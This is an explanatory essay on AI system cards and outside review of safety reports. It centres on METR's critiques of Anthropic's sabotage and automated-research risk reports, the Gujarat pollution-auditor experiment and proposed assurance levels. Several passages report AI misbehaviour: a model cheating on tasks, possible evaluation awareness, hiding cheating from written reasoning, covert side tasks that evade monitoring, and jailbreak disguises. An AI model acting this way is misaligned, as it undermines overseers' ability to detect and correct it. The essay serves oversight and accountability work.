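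The models in MetaGAI are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably miss less. They would still do poorly where the source contains little information. On average, the models filled in more than 70 percent of the fields on basic details and performance, but less than half of those on ethics and maintenance. A model can also accurately reproduce a paper's exaggerated claims. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating the output as a draft for a person to review.

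Checking a card may be a better use of language models than writing one. Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos Preview found no false statements. But Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.8's speculation about how graders would mark its work did not affect its behaviour, and Mythos Preview pointed out that the company had not run a test designed to detect such an effect. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements, and published the review.

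An outsider reading only the card could not have compared it with what staff were telling one another. But Mythos Preview could see only what staff had written down, and its developer, Anthropic, chose the question and decided whether to publish the answer. In a trial without careful instructions, the model found its own review of the previous card and wrote almost the same thing again. Anthropic had told it not to look for small mistakes, so finding a reversed caption would require a separate check, like the one the reader ran on the Mythos Preview charts.

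### Why the reasons go out of date first

A company can rerun its tests every night and have a script update the scores in a card, but the script can't check whether the card's existing reasoning still follows from the new scores. The more of a card the company automates, the more likely the card is to combine new scores with old reasoning. Readers may then trust that reasoning more than they should because the card shows the current date.

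Suppose a card reports that a model gives wrong drug doses in 2 percent of answers and concludes that a pharmacist's usual checks will catch them. After an update, the script that writes the card changes the figure to 6 percent but leaves the conclusion, although nobody has asked whether pharmacists can catch three times as many errors. The conclusion could also become false while the figure stays the same, if pharmacists came to trust the model and stopped checking.

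The June rewrite of the Fable 5 card shows how one decision can require changes throughout a document. When Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard on AI research with a visible one, it had to rewrite the description, delete a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard, and mark some concerns about the model's welfare as applying only to the earlier version. It also removed the word "further" from a sentence that had implied the safeguard was different in kind from the others. Someone had to understand the card's argument to find these problems, because updating a score would not have revealed them.

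Developers could reduce the risk by giving each judgement its own date and author, and listing the results it depends on. If one of those results changes by more than a set amount, the software would mark the judgement as out of date until its author confirms or rewrites it. For facts that no test measures, such as how carefully pharmacists check, the author would need to set a review date.

### A running record of hazards and fixes

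*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that developers would keep updating for as long as the system is in use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, borrow from the way the software industry handles security flaws. A publicly known flaw gets a CVE number, so that everyone who uses the affected software can refer to the same problem and check whether they have the fix. The paper proposes a similar identifier, the AI Safety Hazard ID, for safety problems in AI systems.

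The Hazard-Aware System Card would list security flaws and safety hazards together, including those the developer has fixed. It would also describe the system's intended use, model, data, test results and known limits. Software could read much of the card, so a hospital's computers could warn staff when a new hazard affects a product they use. Hazard ID numbers would be most useful when many companies build on one model, because a pharmacy app and a counselling app could look up the same hazard even if their developers describe it differently.

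A security patch usually fixes a specific vulnerability, and an engineer can check that the old attack no longer works. Flattery or bad medical advice is harder to mark as fixed, because an update might make it rarer without ending it, and later training might bring it back. Each hazard entry would therefore need to include a test, the failure rate before and after the fix, and the version tested. The developer would have to repeat the test after every update.

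## Outside review of a developer's safety report

A developer can also ask outsiders to look for mistakes in its safety documents. Reviewers can test the model themselves and see whether they get similar results, or they can take most of the developer's results as given and check whether those results support its conclusions.

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot gave dangerous advice in 3 of 1,000 test conversations and concludes that pharmacies can use it without supervision. A tester would run another 1,000 conversations and might find 3 dangerous answers again, or 30. Someone reviewing the company's argument would ask whether the test conversations resembled those in a pharmacy, and point out that at that rate, a chain with a million customers a year could expect 3,000 dangerous answers.

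### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four models then used in ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI (2025) published its results that August but warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

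Grading caused the most trouble. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as translating it or asking how people did the same thing in the past. A program graded the replies, and the main score covered only the most harmful tenth of attempts. The Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

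The program often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. In one test, a landlord wanted help disguising prejudice against disabled people, old people and babies. Sonnet 4 passed because it refused outright, while Opus 4 failed because it listed lawful ways to choose tenants, such as checking income and references. Every model lost marks through such grading errors, but the Claude models lost more.

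Counting only the worst attempts makes marking errors more serious. Sixty questions with 20 disguises each give 1,200 attempts, and the worst tenth is 120. If the program wrongly marked 30 safe replies as complete failures, only 2.5 percent of its marks would be wrong, but a model that made no real mistakes could score 75 percent instead of 100.

Other results were also hard to compare. OpenAI's testers developed one set of conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular models, then replayed it to the others, so they could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. The Claude models also resisted some requests in rarely used languages, apparently because they didn't understand them, and a later model that learned those languages would lose that protection. Anthropic's team called the science of such tests "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic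 Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

OpenAI looked for kinds of bad behaviour but did not try to estimate how likely they were in real use. A developer has to make that estimate in a risk report, and a second set of test scores can't show whether the developer reasoned well.

### How METR checks an argument

METR has checked the reasoning in several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR looked for weak points in this argument rather than building a separate case for or against it, in a process that took about ten weeks (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

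1. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and showed it which passages the company planned to redact. Soon afterwards, METR also received a draft review by another team inside Anthropic.
2. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.
3. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the two. It managed only one interview before publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.
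4. METR requested more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software. Anthropic replied in writing and in calls.
5. METR sent its criticisms, Anthropic revised the report, and METR revised its review to match. Anthropic then checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing.

The checklist covers facts that an outsider could not learn from a report or from using the model. One item is that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability METR cared about. Another is that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that people who knew the facts could notice a false one.

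These questions exposed a mistake that METR could not have found by reading the draft. Anthropic monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before they act. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating but leave it out of its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that it had applied a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It rewrote parts of the report and later explained in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with the problem in several models. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication within Anthropic.

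### Judging the redactions

Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, but METR can because it has read both the redacted and unredacted versions. It assesses how much the developer removed, whether the stated reasons are accurate and outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and whether any missing passage bears on a point where METR and the developer disagree.

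In 2025, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were small and justified. They mostly concerned how the company trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. But METR had relied on some of the redacted information to judge how capable Opus 4 was, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise what was missing. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the model, adjusted for improvements in method. METR found the estimate persuasive but could not directly verify it.

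The next report had five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to "intellectual property protection." METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. None of this affected METR's conclusions, but only someone who had read the redacted text could have supplied these details.

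In a later report, Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it did not publish in full. The unpublished evidence had never been in the report, so METR had no redactions to judge, and it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that evidence. A developer could therefore get a favourable opinion of its redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the draft.

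### Three ratings for each claim

METR rates each important claim in three ways. The first rating, adequacy of information, covers whether the developer presented the evidence clearly and whether it could easily have settled a doubt by sharing more. The second, analytical rigour, covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer's confidence matches the strength of the evidence. The third is METR's own agreement with the claim, which can rest on evidence from any source.

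On the first two ratings, a claim can be "sufficient", have "significant issues" (which METR called "non-critical" in 2025), or have "critical issues". METR uses "critical issues" only for problems that make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and did not use the label in any of its first three reviews.

The separate ratings were useful in March 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. These are some results from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), with the claims shortened.

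| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, consistent goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
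| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult, given the company's security and monitoring | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

A single grade would have hidden most of this. METR accepted that the assessment had found no dangerous goals, but was unsure whether the assessment would have detected any that existed.

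### Weak support for a very low risk

METR's main doubt about the assessment was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that the scenarios were artificial and behaved well for that reason (evaluation awareness). METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and cheat-detection methods for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR took it as a sign that the assessment might have missed other problems, including more serious ones.

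A weakness in one claim can weaken others that depend on it. Anthropic considered eight general ways sabotage might lead to disaster and argued that each added little risk. METR fully agreed about five of them. It only "mostly" agreed about the other three, because Anthropic's arguments for those relied on the alignment assessment.

METR's second major objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its staff and made few testable predictions about long tasks. METR thought tests could still set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

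METR also learned that one published result was probably wrong. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, and had reported that it was significantly better at this than earlier models. The company then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower. A lower score would make the model look less dangerous and so slightly strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

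Anthropic settled some of METR's objections with private answers, which did not help anyone else check the report. METR first found a significant issue with how Anthropic scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic supplied further results and explained that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. In another case, METR withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained privately why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR marks such cases in its review, so readers can see that an answer exists, but they have to trust METR's judgment that it was a good one.

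Overall, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen answers about automated research

In May 2026, METR published a harsher review of a different argument. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered the danger that AI could take over so much research and development that technology, especially AI itself, would advance dangerously fast. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating all the work involved.

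Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave much support to the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the ability of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff how likely it was that, within three months and with better supporting software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

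At first, however, three participants had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, but it later learned that one had never directly done so. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no.

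According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. One answer in sixteen would probably not have changed the conclusion, but Anthropic used "none" to support a claim of very low risk, and even one participant who thought the model had reached the threshold would have mattered.

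The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would tick the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The staff's answers therefore couldn't help a reader decide whether the model had a 1 percent or a 40 percent chance of reaching the threshold, because well-informed staff would tick the lowest box in either case.

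METR found several other reasons to distrust the result:

- **The wording.** Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out. It put the crucial question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **The follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Even without any pressure, this would correct misunderstandings in one direction and leave those in the other. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
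- **The participants' judgement.** METR has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and doubts from that experience that people can judge such effects well. The 16 participants' own estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, although some of that spread may reflect their different jobs.
- **The sample size.** Even if all 16 had clearly answered no, the 95 percent Wilson interval would run from zero to about 19 percent. Nearly a fifth of Anthropic's technical staff could have disagreed, and that assumes the company chose the participants at random, which it did not.

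Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic asked whether the model could replace a researcher, and AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone. METR gives the example of models that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without explaining why AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted to see the argument.

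In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research in any dangerous field.

### Why a correct conclusion is not enough

A reader could reasonably ask why any of this matters if the risk really was very low, since Anthropic reached the right answer and the badly designed survey harmed nobody.

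A risk report should give readers grounds for believing its conclusion, since most of them can't test the model themselves or question the company for two months. Readers who believed Anthropic because of the survey were right by luck, because they would have had the same reason to believe the conclusion if the model had been much closer to replacing a researcher.

The better evidence for releasing Opus 4.6, months of uneventful public use, also came too late to guide Anthropic's decision. A company that regularly relies on such evidence to make up for a weak argument is using its customers to find out whether the product is safe.

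A faulty method also becomes more dangerous as models improve, because a company that reuses the survey for its next model may get the same reassuring result when that model is much closer to the threshold. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting signs that AI was speeding up its research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, METR assessed Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations had disagreed in May about the quality of an argument whose conclusion they shared, and by November they also disagreed about whether the early warning should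 have been triggered.

METR's rating scale makes this kind of failure easy to overlook. Under that scale, a problem with the reasoning counts as critical only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion. In May, METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would probably have classed some issues as critical unless Anthropic supplied enough further evidence of its own. The rating for analytical rigour therefore depends partly on facts that Anthropic did not use in its reasoning. Someone who reads only the summary table sees "significant issues" and "agree", and could miss METR's statement that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. A fourth rating, for whether the report alone justifies the conclusion, would make this clear.

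### What Anthropic changed

During each of these reviews, Anthropic revised its documents or was about to revise them, though the changes ranged from new information to a single added word.

| Review | Changes to Anthropic's report | Effect on METR's list of issues |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Revised the account of pressure on the models' written reasoning, disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of computing power, and addressed many other criticisms | Fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor |
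| March 2026 | Revised the arguments about where dangerous goals might come from and which abilities sabotage would require, among others | METR removed 2 significant issues, 6 minor ones and 1 that Anthropic had already settled privately |
| May 2026 | METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer, and to add that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements in software | METR removed 1 significant and 1 minor issue |

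The March changes included the most useful kind, making a private answer public. Anthropic had reported that it did not trust the results of one test because it had not got the model's best performance, but it had not said how the model scored. It told METR privately that the score was low, then added information to the report that led METR to drop the point entirely.

The expected changes in May would make Anthropic's description of its survey accurate but would not improve the survey itself. They were enough for METR to raise its rating for adequacy of information, which covers how the company presents the evidence it has. All the significant issues with the reasoning remained. To fix them, Anthropic would have had to run a new survey with more people, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 percent", as METR recommended, or find better evidence.

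A developer can answer an objection by adding evidence or by deleting the sentence that prompted it, so a report with fewer issues isn't always more informative. Readers need the earlier version of the review to tell which the developer did. In 2025, METR published only its final review and gave the earlier totals in a footnote. In 2026, it published reviews of both the original and revised versions of the report each time, with a list of every issue it had removed. METR (2026) advises readers to read the March review of the original version, which shows what the company had written before anyone outside objected.

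### What METR had to take on trust

When METR published its first review, it said it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. It warned that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. METR could not check the estimate of computing power, spoke to one employee, and learned about internal experiments mostly from what Anthropic chose to describe.

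METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report, so its agreement about automated research doesn't extend to them. Some reviews also draw on much less evidence than others. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could check its reasoning, but would have found it almost impossible to spot an error like the missing survey answer. A developer that writes "METR reviewed this report" in a card should therefore specify which sections METR read and what else it saw.

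Reviewers can make their own assessment and also review the developer's argument. METR did both in the autumn of 2026, when it used extensive internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and reviewed the company's written argument. This made METR less dependent on Anthropic's account. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public still has to rely on METR.

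METR's questions exposed two factual errors, one about training pressure and the other about the missing survey answer. In each case, METR asked for more detail and Anthropic supplied the fact that contradicted its earlier statement. Asking was useful, but it has limits, because a developer that wanted to deceive its reviewers would have repeated its first answer.

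## What reviewers need in order to be independent

METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic could refuse next time. METR still published plenty of criticism. But most readers can't check a review themselves, so they need to know what the reviewer stood to lose by being harsher.

Reviews can come to say what companies want even if no reviewer takes a bribe. Suppose five equally honest firms review AI safety reports but differ in how much evidence they expect. Three would approve a borderline report and two would object to it. A company that asks around before hiring will pick one of the three. If every company does this, the two strict firms will soon run out of work, and only lenient reviewers will be left, even though none of them has changed its standards.

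Price competition has the same effect. If clients only want a favourable report, a firm that skips the expensive tests can charge less than one that runs them. AI reviewers also depend on developers for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so a reviewer who embarrasses a developer may not be given access to its next model. This puts pressure even on reviewers who take no money from the company.

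It is hard to measure how much such pressure changes reviewers' reports, because somebody has to find out the truth separately. Four economists measured it for pollution auditors in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the industrial state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator.

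The system had good formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

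The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions. Working with the regulator, the researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for their audits in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
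3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

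The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that they might.

Auditors hired by the factories they audited reported 93 percent of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit, and 73 percent as in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 percent of readings were over the limit and only 19 percent fell in that band. Many auditors had evidently made up numbers low enough to pass.

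The next table covers all the pollutants together. Its figures are approximate, because they come from adding up the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | Within the limit, according to the auditor | Within the limit, according to the repeat check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires its own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore eliminated about four in five false reports of compliance. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

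Factories under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The size of this effect is less certain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

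Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because accurate reports mattered most to factories with very high readings. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for exceeding the limit slightly, but it did so in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

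Because the researchers changed four things at once, they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could have taken higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecked their work, and with rechecks alone, factories could still have looked for a lenient firm. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

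### What may not carry over to AI

The repeat check is the hardest part to copy. A college can measure the same pipe ten days later with the same kind of instrument and compare the two numbers, but an AI reviewer often has to judge whether an argument supports its conclusion, and competent people can disagree about that. If reviewers earned a bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer, they might learn to give the most conventional opinion.

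Someone could still recheck the factual parts of a review, for example by rerunning a sample of its tests or asking the company's staff the same questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might judge auditors by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work. A repeat audit would be the closest equivalent to the colleges' visits, but the company would have to open its records twice.

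Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and their organisations specialise. Apollo Research looks for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so randomly assigning one to do the other's work would not be useful. A reviewer also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues think longer assignments may be better where audits are complicated, as in finance.

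Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. An accurate review of an AI developer will change the developer's behaviour only if customers, insurers or governments act on it.

The AI reviewers may also be more honest to begin with. METR publishes its reasoning under its own name, and a small group of well-known reviewers has more reputation to lose than dozens of obscure ones. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in concentrated markets, but note that it failed to keep reporting reliable in the United States when regulators weren't watching. Their experiment shows that certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence can all fail when the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer, though it isn't evidence that AI reviewers slant their findings.

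### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to tell readers how thoroughly they checked them. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | When it might be possible |
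|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | That the parts it sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
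| 3. High | Works with the company for years and can examine any model, record or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Monitors continuously, with several independent teams, tamper-evident hardware records and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Possibly late 2027 |

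In the invented card entry for a coding model, the model solved 14 of 100 hacking exercises, and the developer wrote that its staff had read the records of all 86 failures and found none caused by faulty software. An auditor giving limited assurance would probably have to accept this claim, while one giving moderate assurance might read 20 of the records, chosen at random. If faulty software had caused five of the failures, the sample would miss all five about one time in four.

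At a high level of assurance, the auditor could read every record and would have watched the tests run. At the highest level, it would also use hardware records to check that the developer hadn't rerun the tests, got a worse result and hidden it.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at level 1 and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach it. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every developer whose systems are within a year of the most advanced, and level 2 as an early goal for the leaders. METR has since used much more internal data from Anthropic, which brings its work closer to level 2. But an auditor at that level should also confirm that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

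The authors think Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor can't be sure it has seen everything. An employee could switch off a safeguard in seconds, or carry a model's weights out of the building on a memory stick. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor would need to account for the company's computing power, and no technology can do that reliably yet. The authors want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and trials.

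The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would benefit if companies bought more audits. These ties are a reason for caution about their view that the industry needs many more audits, but less of a reason to doubt their account of what audits miss, since that account limits what their employers can claim.

Even a thorough audit can mislead if it covers too little of the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected while staff use a more dangerous model internally with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions. A level 1 audit mostly can't do this, so a developer that cites one in a card should name the system the auditor examined.

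### Findings that expire

An audit can go out of date, just as a card can. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to every finding, such as the model version, the safeguards in place and how customers reach the system. If a condition no longer held, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone checked it again.

Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a coding assistant is safe to sell because a filter screens every request. In June, the company exempts one large customer from the filter. The March finding would immediately stop covering that customer, and the company would have to show that the assistant was still safe, even if nobody had proved that it had become dangerous.

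How often an auditor needs to check something depends on how fast it changes. A company's safety culture and chain of responsibility change slowly, so a detailed review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor filters and model behaviour continuously.

Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this for AI. If every edit to a system prompt invalidated an audit, few audits would stay valid for a week. But a company can't be the only judge of which changes matter. OpenAI considered its April 2025 update to GPT-4o fairly subtle, even though it made the model flatter users, so it might not have reported the change. Outsiders could run their own small set of tests every day and report when the answers shift. One early project, stampr-AI,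 already checks whether the model behind a developer's service has changed.

### What reviewers should disclose about themselves

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that a report on an AI evaluation should describe the reviewer and the circumstances of the review as well as the model. This information could go in a separate document or in a section of a system card. The researchers graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much of it they disclosed, scoring each subject 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

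| Subject | What the reviewer should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system and purpose, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The method, and how to interpret the results | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected and paid the reviewer, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
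| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report mistakes | 1.10 |

The 20 reports described the tests much better than the conditions under which people ran them. Only seven gave details of access or resources. Only three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly for people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, so readers could not have applied an expiry rule to any of them.

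The seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, all scored zero for integrity, as did the thirteen cards and papers that developers wrote themselves. Readers most need to know who hired the reviewer when a report comes from an outside evaluator, though a section on this might seem out of place in a developer's own card or paper.

A zero does not mean that the reviewer had something to hide. Staufer and colleagues graded only disclosure, so a report would get full marks for admitting that nobody had checked it and explaining why. One of the ten experts they interviewed suggested that evaluators leave out such information because they are short of time or believe the technical details are enough to prove the quality of their work.

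Filling in an audit card would take some of that scarce time, and readers would find it hard to verify the answers. Disclosing who paid for a review helps readers decide how far to trust it, but it can't remove the conflict of interest or make the review more accurate. Gujarat's regulator always knew that factories paid their auditors, and it trusted the results so little that it barely looked at them.

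### The terms METR negotiated

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses METR's own arrangements in unusual detail. The report is a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The table compares the terms of this assessment with those of METR's first review of Anthropic, some of which come from METR (2025).

| | Review of Anthropic, 2025 | *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 |
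|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and internal review, samples of data from alignment tests, and internal evidence on how autonomous Claude Opus 4 was | Each company's most capable internal models, with their full written reasoning, and confidential information on their abilities, use and monitoring |
| Publishing confidential evidence | METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist | Each company decided which of its information METR could publish |
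| Control over the text | Anthropic checked the review for confidential information | The companies had no right of approval, and saw a draft a week before publication |

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. The new terms are clearly better because a company could withhold a fact but not rewrite METR's conclusion.

METR promised to point out redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these redactions individually because it did not consider them relevant enough.

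Companies could also leave the trial without anyone outside knowing, at any time before they approved the use of their confidential information. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left after reading METR's private assessments. The public would have seen a report on the other four, as if only four had taken part. Readers can't tell whether something like this happened. A reviewer could prevent this by publishing the list of participants at the start.

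METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced the terms and some of its later decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but a reviewer that needs a good relationship with the company has less reason to cut the ones that flatter it. A reader commented on METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

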